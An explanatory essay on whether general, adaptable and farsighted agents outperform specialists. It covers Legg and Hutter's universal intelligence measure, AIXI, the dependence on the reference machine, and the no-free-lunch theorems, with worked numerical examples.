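# Adaptable and specialised agents: when generality and foresight raise performance

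## What specialised, general, adaptable and farsighted agents are

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Chess programs, robot arms, bacteria and taxi drivers are all agents. Some agents do one thing very well and little else. Others get by in many settings, learn when the setting changes, and consider the later effects of their actions. Agents of this broader kind sometimes perform better, but "perform better" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about generality comes from people using the phrase in different senses.

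### Agents, environments, policies and value

The environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. For a taxi driver, it is the town, including its roads and passengers. The driver observes streets, traffic and people hailing taxis, acts by turning, stopping or driving on, and occasionally receives a fare as a reward.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) models an agent and its environment as two parties taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent sends back an action, which it may choose using the whole record of the exchange. The reward is a number, and the agent's goal is to collect as much of it as it can. The framework leaves open what earns the reward. For example, a driver may earn reward for speed in one town and for politeness in another, and a newly arrived driver has to find out which.

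A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it has observed into an action. "Wait at the station until a train comes in" is a policy, and so is an elaborate search through every possible route. Value is the total reward an agent can expect in a given environment, so the same policy can have different values in different environments. For example, a driver who waits at the station has a high value in a town full of commuters and a value near zero in a town without trains.

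### Specialised, general, adaptable, farsighted

An agent is specialised if its makers built or trained it for one environment or a narrow set of them. A practical sign of this, according to Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), is that a human typically has to reprogram or reconfigure the system when the context changes a little, as with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. A general agent performs well in many different environments or on many different goals.

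Generality comes in degrees and is separate from skill. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), discuss a Google DeepMind scheme that grades the two independently. In that scheme, the Go program AlphaGo is a "virtuoso" but narrow system, extremely strong within one game. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), argue that because every agent has limited resources, generality can only mean comprehensive performance up to some level of difficulty. By this definition, an agent that solves all the easy problems in every field but none of the hard ones is very general but not very capable.

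Adaptability is an agent's ability to become competent in an unfamiliar environment. The faster and more widely an agent learns, the more adaptable it is. An adaptable taxi driver, for example, can move to an unfamiliar town and earn as much as the local drivers within a month.

Foresight means choosing an action for its later consequences as well as its immediate reward. A farsighted taxi driver takes a poor fare to the concert hall because the concert ends in ten minutes and people leaving will need rides. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats foresight as part of what makes an agent effective.

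A common way to set how far ahead an agent looks is to discount future rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives *i* steps from now by γ^*i*, where γ is between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter use γ = 0.95 as an example. A reward of 0.7 then counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away, so the agent in effect plans no more than about 20 steps ahead. They are unhappy with any fixed limit like this because, for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

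Another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows how much an agent's ranking depends on when measurement stops. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step and sticks with it. A second spends 80 steps exploring, earning only 0.2 per step on average, and then earns 1.0 on every step. After 100 steps the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. It is still ahead at step 500, and exploration would look like a mistake if the comparison stopped there. The explorer draws level at step 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 steps.

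Foresight is easier with a world model, a representation that predicts what each action will lead to in each situation. The driver's world model is a mental map good enough to try out a route in the head before driving it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) defines a world model formally as an approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. Standard treatments of reinforcement learning count a world model as optional, since a driver can also drive by habit.

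In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and the training procedure makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and it is the main component of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a general-purpose model that developers train further on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning turns a generalist into something close to a specialist, which makes it harder to say whether a good result in radiology would be evidence for generality or for specialisation.

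### Knowing many things and being able to learn new ones

People often use "general" for two abilities that an agent can have separately, competence at many tasks and the ability to learn new ones. Suppose one taxi driver has memorised routes for fifty towns. The driver will seem like a generalist in those towns but be lost in any other. A second driver knows no towns but can learn a new one in a week. On the first morning, the first driver will do better in any of the fifty towns. After a month in a town, the second driver may do better, even if it is one of the fifty.

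Psychologists have had the same argument about people. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns faster but the adult makes fewer mistakes. They attribute the difference to time scale. Solving a hard problem immediately depends mostly on experience, and with unlimited time even blindly trying every possible solution may work, so intelligence lies in learning as quickly as the problem allows. They also note that most standard intelligence tests are static and measure only what someone knows and can solve today, so a person with a great capacity to learn but a poor education will score badly.

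Skill at a task is weaker evidence of general ability in a program than in a person. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can safely infer that they can learn other things too. We can't infer this about a program, because developers can give it as much skill at a task as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Its skill then reveals little about how it would cope with something new. In Chollet's view, testing on more tasks does not fix this if developers can prepare for them in advance. The tasks have to be new to both the system and its developers.

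The definitions in current use are not consistent on the point:

- *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) quotes an early definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that asks for both abilities, solving varied problems and learning to solve ones unknown when the system was made.
- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts either one. Its general-purpose systems "can perform or can be adapted to perform" a wide range of tasks.
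- Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a position paper with Yann LeCun among its authors, sort definitions by whether a system can *do* tasks out of the box or can *learn* to do them. They want the field to aim for learning, and to measure it by speed.

Sources can draw the line between specialised and general systems in different places. Goldfeder and colleagues present AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, as the archetype of a successful specialist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. The two sources hardly disagree about what the software does, but a count of "wins for specialists" would depend on which definition the counter used.

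### Four different claims

The claim that generality raises performance could mean any of these:

1. On average over many environments, general agents collect more reward than specialised ones.
2. In a single environment that nobody could identify in advance, a general agent does better.
3. On one known task, and with a fixed budget of money, data and computing power, a general agent does better.
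4. The most capable AI systems of the future will be general ones.

The claim about averages depends on how one takes the average. Legg and Hutter observe that it is impossible to weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them. The choice of weights strongly affects which agent has the highest average performance.

A small game from the same paper illustrates the claim about an unidentified environment. Each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to say "one" every time, which is right half the time and earns an average of 50 cents a round. An agent that can only say "one" is a specialist in fair coins. If the coins are instead weighted so that each lands heads nine times in ten (a figure chosen only for illustration), two heads come up in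 81% of rounds and exactly one head in 18%. The specialist's average income drops to 18 cents a round, while an agent that keeps count, notices the pattern and switches to "two" will then average 81 cents. If the coins are fair, counting gains nothing, and an early run of double heads may mislead the agent for a while. Adaptability helps in this game to the extent that there is real doubt about whether the coins are fair.

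When the environment is known, a general agent can match the best specialist but never beat it. Hutter makes this precise in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, where a known environment has an optimal policy and no other policy has a higher expected reward in it.

Actual specialists are rarely the best possible ones, so this argument doesn't settle the claim about known tasks. The resources for finding a good policy are limited, and Goldfeder and colleagues argue that this favours specialists even more. Effort spread over many tasks leaves less for each, and tasks that compete for the same capacity in a model can cause negative transfer, a loss of performance on one task caused by training on others. They grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Which effect is larger probably varies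 from task to task and can only be determined by experiment.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect developers and users to neglect systems that are too costly, too unreliable or not accurate enough in the domains that matter, and they conclude that specialists have the better prospects. This forecast about future AI needs further premises. Even if specialists perform somewhat better on each task, a buyer might choose one general system to avoid maintaining forty specialised ones, or because they don't yet know which tasks will come up.

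So evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. AlphaFold's success is evidence of what concentrated effort can do for a known task, but not of how a protein-folding program would perform across a thousand environments, where it would presumably do terribly. Similarly, an agent can have the best average performance across environments and still lose to a specialist in each one.

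### When the specialist comes out ahead

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a specialist scores 1.0 in its own environment and 0.1 in any other, and a generalist scores 0.7 everywhere. Let *p* be the share of the time that the specialist's own environment comes up. The specialist's average score is then

1.0 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.9*p*.

This is greater than 0.7 only if *p* is greater than 0.6 / 0.9, which is two thirds.

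| Share of time in the specialist's environment | Specialist's average | Generalist's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 66.7% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The bottom row shows the case of a known task, where the specialist wins easily. The other rows fit the claim about averages if *p* is a frequency, and the claim about one unidentified environment if *p* is the probability that the environment is the specialist's own. The table doesn't cover the forecast because it contains no prices.

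The two-thirds threshold depends on the agents' scores. If the specialist scores 0.4 instead of 0.1 outside its own environment, it has to be in that environment only half the time to match the generalist. If instead the generalist's score rises to 0.9, the threshold rises to eight-ninths. If learning and planning use resources worth 0.2 points, the generalist's net score falls to 0.5 and the threshold falls to about 44%.

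The comparison also assumes a lone specialist. Suppose instead that there is one specialist for each environment and a dispatcher who chooses which one to send. If the dispatcher always chooses correctly, the team scores 1.0 in every environment and always beats the generalist. If the dispatcher sometimes sends the wrong specialist, who then scores 0.1, the same equation applies with *p* as the dispatcher's accuracy, and the dispatcher must be right more than two thirds of the time for the team to beat the generalist. The team also needs the resources for all those specialists.

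## Legg and Hutter's ranking of simple agents

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They formalise this definition as a single number for each agent, called universal intelligence, and use it to rank a few simple agents. Agents that learn score higher than a program that only plays chess, and memory and foresight each raise the score further. The ranking is a formal argument that general agents collect more reward on average than specialised ones, and the agents are simple enough that a reader can check much of it by hand.

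### Building the measure

The measure needs one finite number for an agent's success in one environment, and rewards that go on forever could add up to infinity. Discounting solves this, but Legg and Hutter dislike its fixed horizon. They consider dividing the reward *i* steps away by *i*², which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, roughly as a twenty-year-old might plan for the next twenty years. They finally choose a simpler solution, admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of an agent π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), therefore needs no discounting and always lies between 0 and 1.

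The cap does not restrict when rewards arrive. An environment may give 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, or it may give 1/1000 in each of the first thousand cycles (exchanges of action, observation and reward) and nothing afterwards. The timing matters a lot because a slow learner does badly when most of the reward comes early.

It isn't obvious that the universe limits reward in this way. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. For example, the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person. A more accurate model would include a separate goal system that observed the world and assigned bounded rewards, but they treat this system as part of the environment to keep the model simple.

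Legg and Hutter want to include as many environments as possible, but some have no finite description, so no computer could run them as a test. They therefore include every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. There are infinitely many of these, with no limit on their complexity. They can also be random. A series of fair coin tosses qualifies because a program can calculate that each side has a probability of one half, even though it can't predict the results.

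Since the weights can't all be equal, Legg and Hutter need a rule for which environments count for more. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for making the simpler guess, so they give simpler environments more weight.

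Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long irregular string usually has high complexity, because the shortest program has to spell it out. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the definition has to fix a particular universal computer, called the reference machine.

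A very complex environment can also be very easy. Legg and Hutter imagine one with a rich and baffling structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The weights depend only on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty.

Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its weight. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. If K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, the universal intelligence of agent π is

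Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the admitted environments. Υ is the Greek capital letter upsilon. No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter can only argue that one agent's score must be higher than another's.

### A random agent, Deep Blue and a table learner

The lowest-ranked agent chooses its actions at random. Its score is low but above zero, because some environments give reward no matter what the agent does.

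Legg and Hutter next consider the chess computer Deep Blue. Its value in chess is very high, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Deep Blue is useless in other environments, so its total is very low. Its advantage over the random agent is in chess, where the random agent will hardly ever win a game. Legg and Hutter don't explicitly rank Deep Blue above the random agent, and it isn't obvious that they could. If Deep Blue gives the same output in every situation that isn't chess, it will earn nothing in environments that reward variety, where the random agent does fairly well.

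In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) considers an agent that can learn to predict only two sequences, endless zeros and endless ones. These environments have very short programs, so the measure gives them far more weight than chess. Deep Blue can't learn to predict the sequences, so this almost useless agent outranks it. Legg concedes that this is counterintuitive, but notes that the problem only arises with artificial constructions, since any human who can play chess would soon learn to predict a row of zeros. Even so, the measure favours specialists whose speciality has a short description.

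The table learner is the first agent that learns. For each observation, it keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action. It takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Legg and Hutter argue that almost every environment has some structure that such an agent can use, so it should rank above both the random agent and Deep Blue.

Legg and Hutter don't give a particular environment for this step, but a game with two buttons can serve as an example. In cycle *k* the left button gives a reward of 2^(−*k*), and the right button gives none. The random agent's expected total is half of the available reward, or 0.5. The table learner presses buttons at random until the left one gives a reward, and from then on presses left 95% of the time (all of its deliberate choices and half of its random ones). Its expected total is 0.65, assuming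 it treats an untried button as worth nothing and breaks ties at random. Deep Blue gets all of the reward or none, depending on which button its fixed output presses, so it averages 0.5 over this game and the mirror-image game in which the right button gives the reward.

### Longer memory and foresight

The table learner can't connect its present action with its previous one. Legg and Hutter show this weakness with an environment that has two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. In cycle *k* it gives a reward of 2^(−*k*) if the agent's action differs from its previous one, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to alternate. An agent whose table also covers the last two cycles can discover this, so Legg and Hutter rank it above the table learner. They add that extending the memory further in the same way gives still higher scores.

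The next environment is a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest or climb. Resting in cycle *k* earns a reward of 2^(−*k*−4), and climbing earns none. At the top, every action takes the agent back down the slide and earns 2^(−*k*). If the first reward follows the first action, as in Legg's version, the rewards are as follows.

| Cycle | Always rest | Climb and slide in turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
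| 1 | 1/32 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/128 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Total over all cycles | 1/16 | 1/3 |

In the resting column, each reward is half the one before, so the total is twice the first reward, or 1/16. In the climbing column, a reward comes every second cycle and is a quarter of the one before, so the total is (1/4) ÷ (1 − 1/4) = 1/3. Climbing and sliding therefore earns more than five times as much reward as resting.

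An agent that knows these rules but maximises only its next reward will never choose to climb. At the bottom, its next reward is 2^(−*k*−4) if it rests and zero if it climbs. The reward for resting shrinks over time but always stays above zero. The large reward for sliding comes one cycle later, so the agent ignores it. The agent may still climb when it acts at random.

Legg and Hutter therefore add an agent that maximises the sum of its next two expected rewards. Over two cycles, resting twice yields 2^(−*k*−4) + 2^(−*k*−5), which is about 0.09 × 2^(−*k*). Climbing and then sliding yields 0.5 × 2^(−*k*), so the agent climbs. It ranks above the longer-memory agent, which uses the same table.

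Looking two steps ahead is enough only because the slide is short. If the climb took two cycles, the two-step planner would see only rewards of zero and stay at the bottom, while an agent that looked three steps ahead would climb. On a taller slide that agent would stay at the bottom too, so for each increase in foresight there is a slide height at which only the agent that looks further ahead climbs. Looking further ahead can also lower the score, as later examples with board games and simulated prey show.

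### AIXI as the upper bound

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined in earlier work, is at the top of the ranking. It considers every environment in the class that is consistent with what has happened so far, and gives each one an initial probability of 2^(−K(μ)). It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No agent can have a higher universal intelligence, since the measure uses the same weights as AIXI. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from the theory of AIXI. AIXI therefore ranks first by construction, and its rank gives no independent evidence for the measure.

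Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs the uncomputable K and an impossible amount of calculation. If it existed, it would outperform the two-step planner, for example on a taller slide or on any simple pattern too long for the planner's memory.

The agent that does best on average can still lose in a particular environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will say "yes" every time. But unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, since it was the best choice given what the player knew.

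Legg and Hutter don't try to place humans in the ranking. People should do well in simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher than people over the measure's enormous range of environments.

### Checking the inequalities

Legg and Hutter give a short argument for each step up the ranking. The longer-memory agent generalises the table learner, so it can adapt to anything the table learner can, and they conclude that its value is "in general" higher. They use the same phrase for the two-step planner. They don't prove that either agent does better in every environment, or add up the weighted differences to show that the total must favour the more capable agent. The arguments are plausible, but even their own examples include exceptions.

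In the alternating environment, suppose the table learner starts with up and then happens to switch to down. The switch pays 1/4. The agent's table now shows a good average for down and zero for up, so it chooses down again and gets nothing. Down's average falls but stays above zero, and the agent keeps choosing it. The random agent switches half the time. Under the same assumptions about ties and untried actions as in the button game, the expected totals are roughly these:

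| Agent | Expected total in the alternating environment |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect alternation | 0.50 |
| Longer-memory agent | 0.26 |
| Random agent | 0.25 |
| Table learner | 0.18 |

The table learner does worse than random choice here, which is consistent with the claim that it wins in "almost all" environments. The longer-memory agent's result is more surprising, because it barely beats the random agent in the environment where its advantage should be clearest.

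This is because a longer memory needs more data. The figure of 0.26 is for an agent that keeps a separate row for each combination of its last two actions. It has to learn row by row that switching earns reward, while the available reward halves every cycle. In Legg and Hutter's description, the table also records past rewards. Taken literally, this would make learning even harder, because every positive reward in this environment is a different size, so after a success the agent would be in a row it had never seen before.

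The slide has the same problem. After *k* cycles at most 2^(−*k*) of the reward remains, which is less than a thousandth after ten cycles. The two-step planner cannot plan to climb until it has learnt what climbing leads to. On the assumptions above, it rests first in half of all runs, finds that resting brings reward, and then tries climbing only by accident. This happens once in twenty cycles on average, and after twenty cycles less than a millionth of the reward is left. Foresight therefore adds very little reward in many of these runs. An agent that made optimistic guesses about untried actions would climb by the second cycle at the latest.

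The plain table learner sometimes finds the best policy through a mistake. It has nothing to observe, so it can't tell the top of the slide from the bottom. In a quarter of all runs, its first two random choices are both "climb", and it credits the reward for sliding to that action. It then keeps choosing "climb", which is optimal because any action at the top leads down.

These results depend heavily on the timing of the rewards. If the alternating environment gave a reward of 1/1000 for every switch during the first thousand cycles, the longer-memory agent would spend a few dozen cycles learning and finish with a little under 0.95, while the random agent would get about 0.5. The measure includes environments with both kinds of reward timing. I think the ranking is probably right for most natural choices of weights, but Legg and Hutter's examples make the advantage of memory and foresight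 look larger than it is.

Legg and Veness (2011) also provide some experimental evidence. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they built a practical test that uses random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as environments. Short programs come up more often in a random draw, so the sampling itself gives them more weight. They replaced the cap on total reward with undiscounted rewards over fixed-length trials, partly because discounting gives the least weight to late cycles, when an agent has probably learnt the most.

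Legg and Veness ranked more sophisticated agents than the ones above, but the idea was similar. The simplest chose at random, and the next tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Three others used versions of Q-learning, a standard method for estimating how much reward an action will eventually bring in a given situation. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking, while the others kept their order. Legg and Veness think MC-AIXI's complex world model is slow to learn but the most powerful in the end. Their first attempts to make it do equally well in short trials failed.

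Legg and Veness also varied MC-AIXI's memory and planning separately, in trials of 50,000 cycles. More planning effort consistently raised the score. A longer memory helped up to a depth of about eight and then seemed to stop helping, although the error bars were too wide to be sure. They suggest that deeper memory may need longer trials before it helps, which fits the calculation for the alternating environment.

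### Changing the reference machine

The choice of reference machine is a more serious difficulty. Switching from one universal computer to another adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length of any program, because the new machine can run a translator for the old one. For this reason, Legg and Hutter call Kolmogorov complexity "nearly independent" of the machine. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of ten bits changes the weight by a factor of about a thousand.

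Deep Blue could outrank the table learner on a machine where chess has a short enough program. Suppose that on machine A the button game has a two-bit program and chess has a twelve-bit one (real chess would need far more). Machine B runs chess if a program's first bit is 1, and otherwise passes the rest of the program to machine A. On machine B, chess takes one bit and everything else takes one bit more than on machine A. Suppose also that Deep Blue earns 0.90 in chess and the table learner earns 0.05, and that the two agents do equally well in every environment except chess and the button game.

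| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Deep Blue's value | Table learner's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button game | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Chess | 1/4096 | 1/2 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Deep Blue's weighted total | 0.125 | 0.513 | | |
| Table learner's weighted total | 0.163 | 0.106 | | |

On machine A, the table learner scores 0.163 and Deep Blue scores 0.125. Deep Blue leads by 0.513 to 0.106 on machine B, although neither agent has changed. If the button game keeps its weight of 1/4, Deep Blue ranks higher once the weight of chess exceeds about 0.044, which means a program of four bits or fewer.

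Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which its measured intelligence is as close to the maximum as one likes. Their version of the measure uses a slightly wider class of environments and discounts future rewards, but the idea is the same.

Their construction gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after any other action. Almost any departure from the policy then looks disastrous. If AIXI uses a machine of this kind, it will stick to the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. For example, if AIXI has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and the chosen policy gets only every third digit right, AIXI will follow the policy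 and get a third of its predictions right, while a random agent would get half.

AIXI can also rank last when the score is computed with a different machine from the one AIXI uses. Whatever AIXI's first action is, there is an environment that gives zero reward forever after that action and the maximum reward forever after any other. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives this environment almost all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores close to zero, and any agent with a different first action scores close to 1.

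A second result in the same paper doesn't depend on the machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, so Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI has this property gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy.

If a rival did at least as well as your policy everywhere and better somewhere, the two would at some point have to respond to the same history with different actions. But there is an environment that reproduces this history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes your policy's action and zero forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse in this environment, so it can't do at least as well everywhere. By the same argument, the table learner can't do at least as well as Deep Blue everywhere, nor can AIXI do at least as well as the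 table learner everywhere. A general agent can therefore be better than a specialist only on average, not in every environment in the class.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007, well before these theorems, that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They suggested allowing only machines of limited complexity. Among simple machines, they expected the choice to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They also thought the order of their own simple agents was not very sensitive to "natural choices of reference machine". They admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to single out the right machine.

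Machine B above is clearly unnatural, since it has chess built in. Leike and Hutter say that the machines in their proofs "should be considered unnatural" too. But it is hard to say exactly what makes a machine natural. One attempt to define this ranked machines by how easily they simulate each other, but it failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another option is to require short translators between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

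Legg and Veness call the measure's dependence on its reference machine perhaps its most worrying potential problem. A machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour agents that are good with lists. A machine with a built-in model of three-dimensional space and elementary physics might favour agents suited to the real world. BF, the first machine they tried, gave a sensible order. Small changes to it, such as a different number of tape symbols, left the results qualitatively the same. This is mildly reassuring but, as they say, only one data point.

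Researchers also disagree about whether simple environments should count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's ranking depends on some such preference for simplicity, which they also use to answer the no-free-lunch theorems, where all environments have equal weight.

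## The no-free-lunch theorems and the assumption of simplicity

The no-free-lunch theorems show that all methods perform equally well on average when all problems count equally. Under that condition, a careful search does no better than a random one, and a program that learns from its data does no better than one that ignores them. It doesn't follow that general-purpose methods cannot work and that every problem needs its own tailored system, although people often cite the theorems as proof of this.

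### The theorem for search

Suppose an engineer wants the best setting for a machine and can only judge a setting by trying it. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, model such problems with a finite set of points (here, the settings) and a function that gives each point one of finitely many scores. A search algorithm tries a point, receives its score, and uses everything found so far to choose the next point. Wolpert and Macready prove that, averaged over all possible functions, any two search algorithms perform equally well after the same number of tries. This holds for any measure of performance that depends only on the scores found.

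For example, a hill climber moves from each point to its best-scoring neighbour, and a hill descender moves to the worst. Averaged over all possible functions, both are as good as random search at finding high scores. If the climber beats random search on some functions, it loses by the same total on the rest.

The theorem counts only tries at new points and ignores computing time. It also requires finite sets, though Wolpert and Macready note that everything on a digital computer is finite. For functions of real numbers, the tie between algorithms disappears except in a few extreme cases, according to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014).

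### Three points and eight functions

A small example has three points, A, B and C, each with a score of 0 or 1. There are eight possible functions, and seven of them give at least one point a score of 1. The aim is to find a point that scores 1 in as few tries as possible.

| Scores at A, B, C | Tries in the order A, B, C | Tries in the order C, A, B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
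| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Both orders take 11/7 tries on average, or about 1.57, and so do the other four. Adapting to the scores doesn't help, because the search ends at the first 1. A searcher who is still looking has seen only zeros, so every strategy amounts to one of the six fixed orders. Strategies also tie for goals that leave more room to adapt. Once the searcher knows A's score, four functions remain possible. B scores 1 in two of them and C scores 1 in two of them, so A's score gives no reason to prefer either point.

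A formula from Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* confirms the total. The average number of tries is (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *N* is the number of points and *n* is the number of 1s. With three points, the average is 2 for each of the three functions with a single 1, 4/3 for each of the three with two 1s, and 1 for the one function with three 1s, so the total is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11.

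Now suppose that A is a 1 with probability 0.75, while B and C are each still a 1 with probability 0.5. Each function with a 1 at A is then three times as likely as each function without a 1 there. The next table gives the average number of tries when there is a 1 to find, both for this case and for the opposite case, in which A is a 1 with probability 0.25.

| Position of A in the order | A is a 1 half the time | A is a 1 with probability 0.75 | A is a 1 with probability 0.25 |
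| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.57 | 1.27 | 1.92 |
| Second | 1.57 | 1.53 | 1.62 |
| Last | 1.57 | 1.67 | 1.46 |

Starting at A is better than average in the 0.75 case and worse in the 0.25 case. A searcher who knows only that the probabilities are unequal, but not in which direction, gains nothing. If a coin toss decides between the two cases before each search, A is a 1 half the time, and every order again needs 11/7 tries on average. Wolpert (2020) shows more generally, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. He concludes that the choice of algorithm has to reflect the particular structure of real problems, and that it isn't enough to point out that they have some structure.

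Igel and Toussaint show that algorithms tie exactly when all rearrangements of the same scores are equally likely. If A, B and C were each a 1 with probability 0.75, the eight functions would have unequal probabilities, but every search order would still need an average of 9/7 tries. Raising the probability at A alone breaks the tie, because 1, 0, 0 is then more likely than 0, 1, 0. A distribution of problems chosen at random has zero probability of meeting the condition. In practice, some algorithms are therefore almost certainly better than others, but the theorem does not help identify them.

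### The theorem for learning from examples

In supervised learning, a program receives items with their correct labels, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and then has to label items it hasn't seen. Wolpert published a no-free-lunch theorem for this task in 1996. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a simple version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If there are two labels and all possible labellings are equally likely, every program has an expected error rate of exactly one half on the unseen items.

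In the example of the eight functions, a learner who knows the scores at A and B has to guess the score at C. Two functions fit what the learner knows, one with a 0 at C and one with a 1, so either guess is right half the time. Lattimore and Hutter use the example of the colour of the sky. If all sequences of colours are equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies are no evidence that tomorrow's will be blue rather than green.

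Wolpert applies the theorem to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. The user holds back some of the labelled data, tests each method on them and picks the one with the fewest errors. In anti-cross-validation, the user picks the one with the most errors. Under the theorem, there is no reason to prefer cross-validation to anti-cross-validation without an assumption about which problems are likely. Wolpert can hardly imagine a scientist who would recommend anti-cross-validation, but he argues that everyone's trust in held-out tests depends on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state formally.

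### Giving simpler problems more weight

Lattimore and Hutter reject the equal weights. Appealing to Occam's razor, they give more weight to labellings with short descriptions, much as Legg and Hutter do with environments. They then prove that a free lunch exists, meaning that some learner has an expected error below one half.

The proof uses a very simple learner that sees the labels of all but a fixed number of items, say ten. If every label it sees is 1, it guesses 1 for the hidden items too. Otherwise it always guesses 0 or always guesses 1, at least one of which has an expected error of no more than half. The labelling "1 everywhere" has a very short description, so it keeps a fixed share of the weight however many items there are. The description of a labelling with exceptions among the hidden items must also specify where they are, and Lattimore and Hutter argue that the weight of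 such a labelling shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. With enough items, the learner therefore gains more from the constant labelling than it loses on the exceptions.

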